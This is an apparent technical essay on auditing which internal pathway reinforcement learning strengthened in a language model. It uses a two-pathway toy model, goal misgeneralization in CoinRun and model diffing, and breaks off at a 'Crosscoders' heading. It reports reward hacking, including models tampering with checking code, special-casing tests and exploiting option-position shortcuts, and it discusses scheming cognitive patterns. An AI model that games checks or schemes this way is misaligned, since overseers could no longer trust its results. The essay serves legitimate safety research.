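# Telling which internal pathway reinforcement learning strengthened for a rewarded behaviour

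## Why a rewarded behaviour does not reveal its reason

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by scoring its actions and adjusting it so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Developers use it on large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, after those models have learned to predict text. RL scores what the model writes, but different computations inside a model can produce the same words. A model that refuses to help with a burglary may refuse because the request is harmful, or because it contains the word "burglary", and a scorer who sees only the refusal will score both the same. The two reasons lead to different behaviour when someone asks about a historical burglary, or asks for help with a break-in without using the word. To predict what the model will do in such cases, an auditor has to work out which internal computations the reward strengthened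 and which of them the behaviour now depends on, and there is no general method for this yet.

### How reward changes a language model

A language model reads text as a string of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Pretraining fits those probabilities to a very large body of text. Later training is called post-training, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides into three kinds of optimization. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model on example outputs and mostly teaches it the format of an answer. The second, preference tuning, moves the model towards answers that people prefer. One method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), scores the model's outputs with a reward model, a second network trained to predict human judgements. Another, direct preference optimization (DPO),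 instead trains directly on existing pairs of better and worse answers, so the model doesn't need to generate text during training. The third and newest kind is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program scores answers by checking them against a known solution or by running the model's code. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) contrasts this objective signal with the subjective preferences behind RLHF.

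The grader is the test program, reward model or person that assigns the score. A checkpoint is a copy of the model that developers save during training. A training run's starting checkpoint is the copy from which the run began, which may be a raw pretrained model or one that already follows instructions.

The RL algorithms that dominate these stages belong to the policy-gradient family, and they share one update rule. Lambert gives it, in essence, as

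Δθ ∝ Ψ · ∇θ log πθ(a | s)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training can adjust; s is the text so far; a is the next token, or a whole answer if it is treated as a single act; and πθ(a | s) is the probability that the model gives to a. The gradient, ∇θ log πθ(a | s), is the direction to move the weights to increase this probability. Ψ is a single number for how well things turned out. The update raises the probability of a if Ψ is positive and lowers it if Ψ is negative. The algorithms differ mainly in how they compute Ψ. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group's, so it doesn't require a separate critic network.

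The reward enters this formula only through Ψ, which depends on the act and its score, not on how the model came to produce the act. The gradient then changes every weight that could have raised the probability of the act in that context, including weights unrelated to what the designers intended.

Today's language models are transformers, stacks of layers that share a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. Every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Within the layers, attention heads copy information from some tokens to others. The numbers that the network computes on a given input are its activations, and a feature is a direction in them that stands for something a person can name, such as French text or a request for something illegal. The reason for a behaviour could lie in a pathway, a chain of such computation that leads from something in the input to the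 behaviour. For example, one pathway to refusal might begin with a head that copies information from the token "burglary" to the end of the prompt, where later layers turn it into "I can't help with that".

The intended reason is the aspect of the situation on which the designers want the behaviour to depend. A correlate is an aspect that accompanied the intended reason in training, so that relying on it earned the same reward. We can tell which of the two a model uses by what it would do if one changed and the other stayed the same. Suppose a model was rewarded for refusing harmful requests that all contained the word "burglary". If it also refuses a harmless question containing the word ("When did the Watergate burglary take place?"), the refusal depends at least partly on the word. If it helps with a harmful request that lacks the word ("My neighbour is on holiday, how do I get his back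 door open?"), the harm alone was not enough to make it refuse. Dependence comes in degrees, and a behaviour can depend on both aspects. But the word and the harm always occurred together in training, so of the four possible combinations, only the one with both present was rewarded.

### An example with two pathways

Suppose a model refuses a request with probability

P(refuse) = sigmoid(a + b − 2.5), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

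The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The intended pathway has strength a, which is added to the sum only when the request is harmful, and the correlate's pathway has strength b, which is added only when the word "burglary" appears. The threshold is fixed at 2.5. Every training prompt is harmful and contains the word. A refusal gets a reward of 1, and any other response gets 0. At the start, a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, so the model refuses 18% of the time.

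A pathway in a deep network passes through several weights in a row, and the simplest model of this is a product. Let a = u × u and b = w × w, where each strength is the product of two equal weights. Every training prompt switches on both terms, so only the sum a + b affects the reward, and expected reward has the same slope, g, with respect to a and b. By the chain rule, the slope for either of the two u weights is g times the other u weight, and likewise for w. An update with step size η therefore turns u into u(1 + ηg) and w into w(1 + ηg). Both strengths grow by the factor (1 + ηg)², so b stays at four times a throughout training.

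Mathematicians call this arrangement a diagonal linear network. Weights that start equal in such a network stay equal, both under step-by-step gradient descent and under gradient flow, its continuous idealization (*Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks*, 2026). In *Optimization Insights into Deep Diagonal Linear Networks*, Labarrière, Molinari and colleagues (2024) write out the solution for gradient flow with two weights. When the two weights are equal, each strength is its starting value times an exponential of the accumulated slope, so strengths with equal slopes are multiplied by the same factor.

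When training has raised that factor to 5, a = 1 and b = 4, and the model refuses 92% of the training prompts. The table gives the refusal rates for all four combinations of cues, both for this model and for a twin model that started with a = 0.8 and b = 0.2.

| What the prompt contains | Start: a = 0.2, b = 0.8 | Trained: a = 1, b = 4 | Twin's start: a = 0.8, b = 0.2 | Twin trained: a = 4, b = 1 |
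|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and the word | 18% | 92% | 18% | 92% |
| Harm only | 9% | 18% | 15% | 82% |
| The word only | 15% | 82% | 9% | 18% |
| Neither | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

The slope depends only on the sum of the strengths, so the two models have the same expected reward at every step of training. Yet one model refuses mostly because of the word and would help 82% of the burglars who phrase their request differently, while the other refuses for the reason its designers intended. Someone with the complete reward logs of both runs could not tell which model was which.

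Much of this arithmetic depends on the assumptions. If each strength were one adjustable weight instead of a product, training would add the same amount to both strengths rather than multiply both. To reach the same 92%, the strengths would go from 0.2 and 0.8 to 2.2 and 2.8, and the model would refuse 43% of the time on harm alone and 57% on the word alone. The head start would matter far less. With three or more weights in a row, it can matter far more. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the time a pathway needs to become significant is a distance set by its starting weights, divided by a speed set by the correlation between its cue and the target. When two cues are perfectly matched in training, the speeds are equal, so the starting weights alone determine which pathway becomes significant first. If those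 weights are tiny, that pathway ends up with nearly all the strength. The proofs cover regression with a squared error, in the limit where the starting weights approach zero, and a pretrained language model is very different from that. The fixed threshold is also a simplification. If training could move it, the model could also earn the reward by refusing everything.

Each of these variations changes how the two pathways share the growth, but none makes the split visible on prompts where both cues are present, so the training record still isn't evidence of how the growth was divided.

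### Present, strengthened, relied on

An auditor can ask whether a pathway is present in the model, whether training strengthened it, and whether the behaviour depends on it. An answer to one of these questions doesn't settle the others, though people easily confuse them. In the example, both pathways were present before training and training strengthened both by the same factor, but the behaviour depends mostly on the unintended one. An auditor could therefore correctly show that RL made the intended pathway five times stronger even though the model refuses for the wrong reason.

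Training increased the effects of the harm and the word by the same factor of five, but only when the effects are measured in log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of refusing, the quantity inside the sigmoid). The harm's contribution rose from 0.2 to 1, and the word's from 0.8 to 4. This is easy to miss in percentages, because the refusal rate rose from 9% to 18% on harm alone and from 15% to 82% on the word alone, which would suggest two very different amounts of training.

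Real models show the same gaps. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examines models that follow hints in the prompt when they answer multiple-choice questions. The attention heads behind this behaviour already exist after pretraining, and the last RL stage in two public training pipelines then strengthens the hints' effect on the answer. RL therefore made the behaviour rely more on an existing pathway. The finding is narrow, since the tests are mostly multiple choice and the circuit analyses cover models of up to 14 billion weights. It also leaves open what else post-training does to those heads.

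Researchers disagree about whether RL in general only selects among things a model can already do, and *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes both sides. One view is that all correct lines of reasoning are latent in the base model and RL sharpens the choice among them. The update rule gives this view some support, because RL cannot reinforce a correct answer that the model never samples. *Select and Improve* (2026) adds that RL can route different problems to different strategies the model encountered in pretraining. Other researchers hold that RL produces new lines of reasoning, most plausibly at the edge of what the base model can do.

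*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) provides the most direct evidence that RL can produce new features. It tracks individual features through the checkpoints of an RLVR run. The features that RL consistently reinforced were already in the base model, but 13 others had a reasoning score statistically indistinguishable from zero in the first few RL checkpoints and a clearly positive one by the end. A score near zero doesn't prove that a feature was absent, because it might have existed without playing a part in reasoning. Still, the result gives an auditor enough reason not to assume that every candidate pathway is present in the starting checkpoint.

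The pathway that RL strengthened may also not be the intended one. Higher marks in mathematics, for example, need not come from better reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines which features a short RL run changed. The amplified features represented arithmetic operators, formula delimiters and breaks between paragraphs or steps, while the suppressed ones represented the objects and units in the problems. Adding the amplified directions to the base model's activations, at the most effective strength, matched the RL-trained model's accuracy within the margin of error. This held both when an answer had to be in the trained wrapper to count as correct and when formatting was ignored. Much of what the reward strengthened was therefore a way of laying out the work, which the benchmark scores alone would not have shown.

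Dependence on a cue is the easiest to show, provided somebody knows which cue to remove. *Countdown-Code* (2026) is a test environment in which a model can pass by tampering with the checking code instead of solving the arithmetic puzzle. In one experiment, the training prompts ended with the sentence "If you do this without errors, the test will pass perfectly", and two small models learned to exploit the loophole nearly 100% of the time. When the sentence was removed at test time, the cheating almost disappeared. The training log alone could not have shown that the cheating largely depended on this sentence, because the training prompts all included it.

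It is less clear what about that line mattered. In this technique, known as inoculation prompting, developers ask for the bad behaviour during training in the hope that the model will not show it unasked. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026), which reviews the work on it, mentions a finding by Riché and Warncke that part of the effect comes from conditioning on any fixed training prompt, whatever the prompt asks for. If so, the models in *Countdown-Code* may have tied their cheating partly to the meaning of the sentence and partly to its constant presence, two cues that again always occurred together in training.

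### Turner: reward reinforces what produced it

*Reward is not the optimization target*, a 2022 essay by the alignment researcher Alex Turner, argues that a reward strengthens the computations that led to it during training. If an agent is rewarded for putting trash away, the reward strengthens whatever computations led the agent to do so. Whether those included thoughts about reward is an empirical question, but Turner recalls in *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* that prominent forecasters took it as true by definition that RL produces a system that tries to maximize its reward.

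Turner has changed his mind about part of this. His 2022 argument assumed that a system early in RL knows nothing about reward, so it could have no thoughts about reward for RL to strengthen. But language models have read about reward long before their RL begins. Turner now thinks reward-seeking (letting behaviour depend on beliefs about what the grader rewards) is more likely than he once did, though he still does not expect it to arise spontaneously as a model's main aim. One reply to his follow-up goes further, arguing that current evidence points away from pure reward-maximizers but suggests that RL makes capable models at least partly seek something close to reward.

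The update rule partly supports Turner. In the two-pathway example, each weight's slope is g times its partner, so a pathway gains in proportion to the strength it already has, and one with both weights at zero gains nothing. In that case, reward reinforces the computations that were at work. In the single-weight version, however, a pathway at zero gains exactly as much as one at 0.8, so reward would strengthen a computation that contributed nothing to the act, simply because it could have contributed. How closely Turner's slogan fits a real network depends on how the network's weights form its pathways.

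Turner counts Azarbal and colleagues' *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* as a win for his view. They gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, programming problems in which one test case was wrong, so a solution could pass every test only by including a special case for it. When the system prompt included an instruction to pass the tests no matter what, the model wrote such special cases 28% of the time. The researchers drew ten answers to each problem, kept only honest ones, and fine-tuned the model on these with that instruction removed. The model then cheated more than before on new problems of the same kind, whereas fine-tuning on its own ordinary honest answers made it cheat less.

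The kept answers all contained honest solutions, but the model mentioned the test cases in half of the reasoning texts that preceded them. In about a third it stated an intention to pass the tests, and in a fifth it noticed that one was wrong. Training on these texts reinforced the preoccupation with tests along with the honest solutions. Some of the effect might come from statistical quirks that a model passes to a copy of itself, so the researchers also trained other OpenAI models on the same texts. All of them cheated more after this training than after the ordinary kind.

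This is good evidence that the route to an approved answer affects what training produces. It is weaker evidence for Turner's claim about RL, because the model was fine-tuned on filtered samples, with no policy gradient, and essentially on one coding task. The "computation" was also written text. The model learned to imitate the reasoning because the reasoning was part of the training data, just as it would be part of the rewarded act in RL, where every token of the answer gets a share of the credit. The experiment does not show whether the same holds for computations that are never put into words.

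If Turner is right, an auditor would need to know what was happening inside the model when it earned its reward, as well as the final behaviour. That means examining the starting and intermediate checkpoints as well as the finished model.

### Motivations without mechanisms

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris's behavioral selection model treats training as a process that selects among cognitive patterns, a deliberately loose term for whatever in an AI drives its choices. In this model, the patterns most likely to shape the AI's behaviour in deployment are those whose actions in training did most to get them selected. Some patterns aim at reward, or at being selected, for its own sake. A scheming pattern aims to be selected so that it can later use its influence to pursue an unrelated long-term goal. Kludges are bundles of narrower aims, such as satisfying the tests and pleasing the user, that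 happen to add up to a high score. At the optimum, all of these patterns behave the same way in training, but they can behave very differently in deployment.

The model describes a motivation by which inputs lead to which outputs and does not specify the mechanism in between. It also omits some factors, such as the possibility that a system revises its own motives after reflecting on them. Mallen allows that this could matter more than selection does.

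Refusing because of the harm and refusing because of the word produce the same act on every training prompt, so selection favours neither pathway. Something else has to determine which one prevails, and in the example it is their initial strengths. Turner's account and the selection model agree on this, but they would differ over training prompts that separate the cues. If training includes enough harmful requests without the word, relying on the word loses reward. The selection model then predicts that the intended pathway, refusing because of the harm, will gain strength whatever its initial strength. On Turner's account, this can happen only if that pathway is sometimes active when the reward arrives, because otherwise there is nothing to reinforce.

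They also differ on why anyone should look inside the model. If a motivation is a pattern of inputs and outputs, a behavioural test with the right inputs would identify it, and internal evidence is a substitute for tests that nobody has thought of or can run. This holds in the example, where responses to four kinds of prompt are enough to recover both strengths exactly, without inspecting the weights. But a real auditor has no list of every correlate, and the inputs that matter most may arise only in deployment.

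Even a complete set of tests would miss how a pathway's strength is split between its weights. A strength of 1 can be the product 1 × 1 or 4 × 0.25, and the two models behave identically on every possible prompt. But under further training, a product grows at a rate of g times the sum of the squares of its weights, so the 4 × 0.25 pathway starts out growing about eight times as fast. An auditor could ignore this difference when assessing what the model does now, but not when deciding whether to approve the next round of RL.

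## Stating the rival reasons and separating them by behaviour

If two cues always occur together in training, an auditor has to separate them afterwards with inputs that contain one without the other. The classic example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still crossed the levels skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the far end.

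The agent received reward only for collecting coins, but going right led to just as much reward on every training level. Langosco and colleagues call the result goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to do something other than what was rewarded.

Moving the coin didn't settle what the agents were after, because they might have been heading for the end wall. The researchers therefore made that wall permeable. An agent heading for the wall should stop there or come back after passing through. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right. The researchers needed this second edit to separate "go right" from "go to the wall", and they could design it only after recognising the wall as a possible goal.

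Raw success rates can mislead in such tests, because an agent can bump into the coin without aiming for it. When Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *CoinRun*, their agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels, but a crude policy that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got it 55.50% of the time. The 3.63-point difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues used a different baseline, the rate at which an agent would touch a coin it could not see. Their agents missed the real coin less often than this baseline predicts, so the coin may have had some influence on them.

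### From a list of rivals to a cue effect

An audit of a language model begins with a list of the features that correlated with reward. Some are in the training prompts, such as a word, tag, format or topic that was more common where the behaviour was rewarded. Others come from the grader, which may, for example, be a reward model that gives higher scores for length or tidy formatting.

*DynaCF* (2026) describes a way to find out which features of an answer a reward model favours. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ to the same prompt x, the reward model R has a margin of R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻). The method rewrites the preferred answer to make its formatting, length, tone or stock phrasing neutral while keeping its content the same, then computes the margin again. If the margin changes a lot or becomes negative, the reward model was responding to the surface of the answer. *DynaCF*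 is meant for training better reward models, but an auditor could use the same edits to list rival reasons for a rewarded behaviour. Because the method gives a sensitivity score of zero to any answer for which it has no valid rewrite, the auditor should not take a zero score as evidence that an untested feature is harmless.

Each feature on the list becomes a hypothesis about why the model behaves as it does, such as "it searches the web because the question needs outside facts" or "it searches because the prompt has a source tag". The auditor then builds paired inputs, in which one feature changes and the rest stays fixed, and measures

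cue effect = P(behaviour | prompt with the cue) − P(behaviour | same prompt without it)

averaged over many prompts. In the two-pathway example, the word "burglary" has a cue effect of 74 percentage points in one model and 10 in its twin. The clearest prompts for this test are those where the intended reason is absent. If the intended reason is present, the behaviour may already be so frequent that the cue has little room to add to it.

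An auditor can't delete the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question, but can change it. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar did this in a language-model counterpart of CoinRun, described in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026). They turned school maths problems into four-option questions and used GRPO to train ten models on a version in which the correct answer was always option A. Every label was right, but a model could also earn full reward by always choosing A. On test questions with shuffled options, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got about 26% right. The same model trained on shuffled options chose A 33% of the time and got about 67% right.

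The researchers also gave this model a choice between a harmful act and honest work. After the biased training, it picked the harmful act in 84% of samples when that was option A and in none when it was option B. An auditor who saw only the first arrangement might have concluded that the training had made the model prefer harmful acts. The test used a single prompt, but for that prompt the swap shows that the model was responding to position.

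### Planted cues and needless searches

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, used paired inputs to study how a model chooses tools. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, a web search and a Python interpreter. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 problems from the maths collection DeepMath, which usually call for Python. In each run, they added one cue to every question in one half and left the other half unchanged. They then trained the model for 30 steps of GRPO, with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

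Three of the cues were somewhat associated with search: a line giving a web index as the question's source, a tag reading "REFERENCE", and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags, a format common in systems that retrieve documents. The researchers planted these in the factual half. At test time they gave the model maths problems from DeepMath and GSM8K, with and without the cue, and counted how often it searched the web. GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, was not part of the training.

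| Cue planted in the factual half | Searches on DeepMath, with / without cue | Cue effect (points) | Searches on GSM8K, with / without cue | Cue effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer tags | 23.4% / 1.7% | 21.7 | 9.5% / 0.0% | 9.5 |
| Web-index line | 22.6% / 2.7% | 19.9 | 40.1% / 0.9% | 39.2 |
| "REFERENCE" tag | 9.5% / 1.8% | 7.7 | 21.3% / 1.2% | 20.1 |

The cues had almost no effect on the model before training (at most 0.4 points) or on models trained the same way without them (at most 1.8 points), so pairing the cues with factual questions during training produced nearly all of the effect. Accuracy would barely have revealed the largest effect, because the model can search, ignore the results and still answer correctly. The web-index line made the model search on an additional 39.2% of GSM8K problems, but its accuracy was 83.0% with the line and 84.4% without it.

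The reverse arrangement produced no comparable shortcut. The researchers planted three code-related cues in the maths half (the header of a notebook cell, the opening line of a Python script and a tag reading "CODE"), then looked for needless Python calls on factual questions. On questions from the training source, the cell header had an effect of −0.3 points and the tag 0.7. The script line had an effect of 5.2 points, but its effect was already 3.4 before any training and 4.1 after training without it, so little of this effect was due to the planted pairing.

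Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to task competence. During training, the model's validation accuracy rose from about 45% to about 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on maths. In their view, a cue becomes tied to a tool only once the model has learned to use that tool reliably, which it had done for search but not for Python.

The code cues might also have been worse cues, so the researchers swapped them with the search cues. With code cues in the factual half, needless searches on maths problems rose by at most 3.5 points. With search cues in the maths half, needless Python calls on factual questions rose by at most 2.2 points. They conclude that competence makes a shortcut possible and that the shortcut is much stronger when the cue matches the tool in meaning.

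### Does the experiment support the competence explanation?

Only one of the four combinations, search cues with factual questions, produced a sizeable effect. The swap gives good evidence that meaning matters, because the factual questions and the search tool stayed the same while the cues changed. The experiment has no such comparison for competence. Its two halves differ in how much the model improved, but also in subject, tool and test questions, any of which could explain why the code cues failed. It has no case in which a code cue accompanies maths problems that the model has learned to solve with Python.

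Competence may also not be the right word. Before training, the model answered 58% of the DeepMath test problems correctly and only 25% of the factual ones, so it was better at the task on which no shortcut formed. The factual questions differed in that the model improved on them during training.

The update rule suggests another explanation for this, because GRPO reinforces searching only where it raises the score. Searching probably raised the score often on factual questions, and each time the update reinforced searching when the cue was present. If Python calls made little difference to the maths scores, few updates would have reinforced Python, with or without a cue. The shortcut would then depend on how much the reward reinforced the tool call during training, not on how well the model could use the tool.

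To separate the two explanations, one could take a checkpoint that already uses Python well and train it on maths problems with code cues. The model would start out competent but have little left to gain from calling Python, so the competence explanation predicts a shortcut and the reinforcement explanation predicts a weak one or none.

The results of Mishra and colleagues also complicate the link between ability and shortcuts. In the Qwen2.5 family, the larger models mostly avoided the option-A shortcut and kept their high accuracy, while the smaller ones adopted it, which is the opposite of what one would expect if ability made models more vulnerable. One possible reason is that a model that already solves the problems gets full reward in nearly every sample, which leaves GRPO little to reinforce. But ability on the task didn't reliably protect a model either. Llama 3.1-8B reached 82% accuracy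 after training on shuffled options, but fell to 31% after the biased training and chose A 94% of the time.

Yang and colleagues trained each condition with a single random seed. Models trained without any cue showed differences between −3.0 and 5.3 points across the tests, so an effect of 3.5 points is weak evidence. Effects of 20 or 40 points are far larger than any in the controls and are unlikely to be an accident of one run.

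They also varied how reliably the answer tags went with factual questions. The cue effect on DeepMath was 21.7 points when all the tagged training questions were factual, 12.1 when 90% were, 11.7 at 80%, and zero at 70%. CoinRun agents needed far fewer exceptions. Langosco and colleagues found that random coin positions in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that placing the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find it anywhere at test time. Mistakes lose more reward in CoinRun, which may explain some of the difference. An agent that runs past the coin gets no reward, while a model that searches unnecessarily will often still answer correctly, so a few exceptions do little to discourage the searching.

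In further runs, a second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and each unnecessary call reduced the model's reward by half a point. With this penalty, the cue effect on maths problems fell to between 0.0 and 0.3 points. So the penalty worked on those problems, but the model now hardly searched on them, even with the cue present. The link between cue and search might have disappeared, or it might have become too weak to matter where searching is so rare.

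### A study in which reliance on irrelevant features fell

Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that RLVR reduces a model's reliance on spurious features. They took Math500, a set of 500 maths problems, and added one or two irrelevant numerical facts to each. A problem about the value of a function, for example, also states that a = 7 and b = −5, which has no bearing on the answer. Their measure is the share of its accuracy that a model loses:

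Δ% = (accuracy on the originals − accuracy on the edited problems) / accuracy on the originals

For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, this loss fell from 39% before RLVR to about 17% after 2,000 steps of GRPO on ordinary maths problems. A model fine-tuned on another model's worked solutions to the same training problems did better than the RLVR model on the original test, but worse once the irrelevant numbers were added.

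The study's second test comes closer to measuring a cue effect. The researchers held the model's written reasoning fixed, added a sentence such as "I think the answer is w" to the question, where w is wrong, and recorded how much accuracy the model lost. To decide whether a loss was real, they used McNemar's test, which compares the number of problems the model got right only without the suggestion with the number it got right only with it. On Math500, whose problems resemble those in the model's training, the suggestion reduced accuracy by 13.1% before RLVR and not at all afterwards. On addition problems, the loss grew from 7.2% before RLVR to 20.4% afterwards, reaching 58.1% partway through training.

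Fu and colleagues report a correlation of −0.68 between the change in Δ% and the change in the number of tasks on which the answer depended on the written reasoning and not on the suggestion. The p-value is 0.065, so this is suggestive at best. A correlation of that size gives that p-value with eight data points, and the two runs have eight checkpoints in total. If the data points are those checkpoints, two of them are the starting checkpoints, where both changes are zero by definition, and the other six are successive stages of the same two runs.

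Yang and colleagues count search calls whether or not they harm the answer, while Fu and colleagues' Δ% detects a feature only if it makes the answer wrong. The Δ% formula gives a loss of less than 2% for the web-index line on GSM8K, although the line made the model search 39.2 points more often. A model can therefore have a low Δ% and still have a strong shortcut, as long as the shortcut doesn't harm accuracy. A high Δ% may also reflect simple confusion, because extra numbers can distract a model that was never rewarded for using them.

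The bigger difference is that Yang and colleagues planted a cue in training that predicted which tool would earn reward, while Fu and colleagues planted none. In Fu and colleagues' training, a model that uses irrelevant numbers in its calculations or accepts a wrong suggestion will usually lose reward. RL could strengthen reliance on a predictive cue and weaken reliance on irrelevant numbers or wrong suggestions, so the two results need not conflict.

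*Of Chains and Gains* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests this idea directly. The researchers used GRPO to train a model that reads images and text, rewarding it for rating the quality of photographs close to the average human rating. They added a line to each prompt claiming that the photograph came from a good or a bad source. In one run, the claim matched the human rating for about 90% of the photographs. In the other, the researchers shuffled the claims so that they did not predict the ratings. Both runs used the same photographs in the same order, with the same settings.

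Before training, changing the claim from bad to good raised the model's rating of the same image by 0.24 points on a five-point scale. This effect fell to 0.01 after training with shuffled claims and rose to 1.36 after training with predictive claims. Suggesting a rating of 4.50 instead of 1.50 initially raised the model's rating by 0.82 points. That effect fell to 0.01 after training with shuffled suggestions and rose to 1.37 after training with predictive ones. RL thus strengthened the model's existing reliance on a cue if the cue predicted reward and removed it otherwise.

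The model could also learn a cue with no meaning. Before training, a neutral sentence had almost no effect on ratings. After training in which it appeared eight times in prompts for good images and once in prompts for bad ones, it shifted ratings by 0.59 points. These tests used one model and one set of images, but the study's two runs differ only in the cue's relation to the reward, so they are better evidence on this question than a comparison between separate papers. The result is also a reason for auditors to begin their list with features that predicted reward in the training data, even those that the starting checkpoint ignores.

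### What a cue effect leaves open

Paired inputs test only the rival reasons the auditor has listed, and a model may respond to a combination of features that each have little effect alone. A cue effect near zero is evidence against only one reason, and only on the prompts the auditor tried.

Results on one kind of prompt also may not carry over to another. Mishra and colleagues trained their biased models for 200 more steps with shuffled options. This reduced the preference for A on the maths test, though unevenly, but was less effective elsewhere. On 50 questions from MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge, two of the three Qwen2.5-1.5B runs still chose A about 84% of the time.

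An edit can do more than add or remove the intended cue. In one experiment by Yang and colleagues, putting the web-index line before factual questions cut the untrained model's accuracy from 27.8% to 9.6%, before any training could have given the line a meaning. Maths problems don't normally start with such a line either, so a model may react to the oddness of the prompt. Auditors can partly correct for this by making the same edit on the starting checkpoint and on a model trained without the pairing, then subtracting the effects found there. They can also add a neutral line of similar length. Some rival reasons are harder to edit, such as a model's beliefs about its grader, which an auditor can't remove by deleting a word.

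A cue effect also doesn't show which pathway produced it. The web-index line might trigger the search call directly, or it might lead the model to treat the problem as one that calls for looking something up, and therefore to search. Both pathways would produce the same 39.2-point effect, but trying to disable one part of the network would affect them differently.

In CoinRun, training used one component to choose the agent's moves and a second, the critic, to estimate how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimate was highest when the agent stood just in front of the wall, and the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to it. The first component, however, moved the agent straight through the wall. The two components had learned different correlates of the same reward, and watching the agent play revealed only one of them.

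## Comparing the model before and after training

Tests with paired inputs cover only the reasons an auditor has thought of. An auditor who has the starting checkpoint can instead look for whatever training changed inside the model. Researchers call this model diffing, after the tools that show programmers which lines of code differ between two versions. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) consider it most useful for finding tendencies that no existing test covers. People can't read a model's weights the way they read code, so most of the work is turning the differences into something an auditor can interpret.

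### Differences in the weights

The simplest comparison is to subtract each weight matrix before training from the same matrix after training, which gives ΔW. This distinguishes the twins in the two-pathway example. In the model that relies on the word "burglary", the harm pathway's weights grew from 0.45 to 1 and the word pathway's from 0.89 to 2. In its twin, the two pathways' figures are swapped. But this works only because we know which weights belong to which pathway. A single matrix in a language model can have millions of entries, and nobody knows in advance what they do.

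A standard technique, singular value decomposition, rewrites the change as a sum of simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁p₁q₁ᵀ + σ₂p₂q₂ᵀ + …

Each part measures how far the layer's input points in one direction, q, and adds a proportional amount of another direction, p, to the output. The numbers σ give the sizes of the parts, largest first. A matrix with only one part has rank 1.

In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) kept only the largest part of the change that training made to each weight matrix, enlarged it to the size of the whole change and added it to the starting model. They tested this on models trained with five RL algorithms. The rebuilt models came close to the fully trained ones on reasoning tests, and with three of the algorithms they could do slightly better. Models fine-tuned on example solutions, or distilled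 (trained to imitate a stronger model), needed many more parts of the change, and their weight changes were ten to a hundred times larger than those from RL.

Cai and colleagues write that the largest part recovers over 99% of the performance gains, but they mostly report the rebuilt model's accuracy divided by the RL model's accuracy, which doesn't measure the share of the gain recovered. Suppose a model scores 70% before RL and 80% after it, and the rebuilt model scores 78%. The ratio is 97.5%, but the rebuilt model has recovered only 80% of the gain. The model before RL would already have a ratio of 87.5%.

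The result still suggests that RL changes the weights in a much simpler way than imitation does. The largest part of the change also follows a nearly straight path during training. Cai and colleagues extrapolated this path from early checkpoints and shortened training by a factor of up to 2.5. An auditor might therefore see the main direction of change long before training ends.

A simple change to the weights can still reflect more than one reason. If harm and the word "burglary" always occur together in training, one direction q can respond to both. Cai and colleagues also tested parts other than the largest, adding each on its own, and those with large σ improved reasoning substantially too. Showing that one part is enough to produce the gain therefore does not show that the trained model depends on it.

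### Differences in the activations

Activations show what the changed weights do on a particular input. An auditor can give both checkpoints the same text and subtract one set of activations from the other. If each checkpoint continued with its own answer instead, the activations would differ simply because the words did.

A difference in one layer may come from a change that training made in an earlier layer, because the residual stream carries the effects of that change to all later layers.

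The choice of prompts matters even more. In the two-pathway example, the sum a + b rises from 1 to 5 on every training prompt in both twins, so comparing checkpoints on those prompts alone would not tell them apart. To separate them, the auditor has to use paired inputs in both checkpoints and compute

[h_after(with cue) − h_after(without cue)] − [h_before(with cue) − h_before(without cue)]

where h is an activation. This measures how much training changed the model's response to the cue. For the word "burglary", the change in the sum is 3.2 in the first model and 0.8 in its twin.

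That again requires someone to suspect the word. Otherwise, the auditor has only a difference vector for each token, with 1,536 entries in a model as small as Qwen2.5-1.5B and thousands in larger ones. Feature dictionaries are meant to describe such vectors without anyone deciding beforehand what to look for.

### Crosscoders

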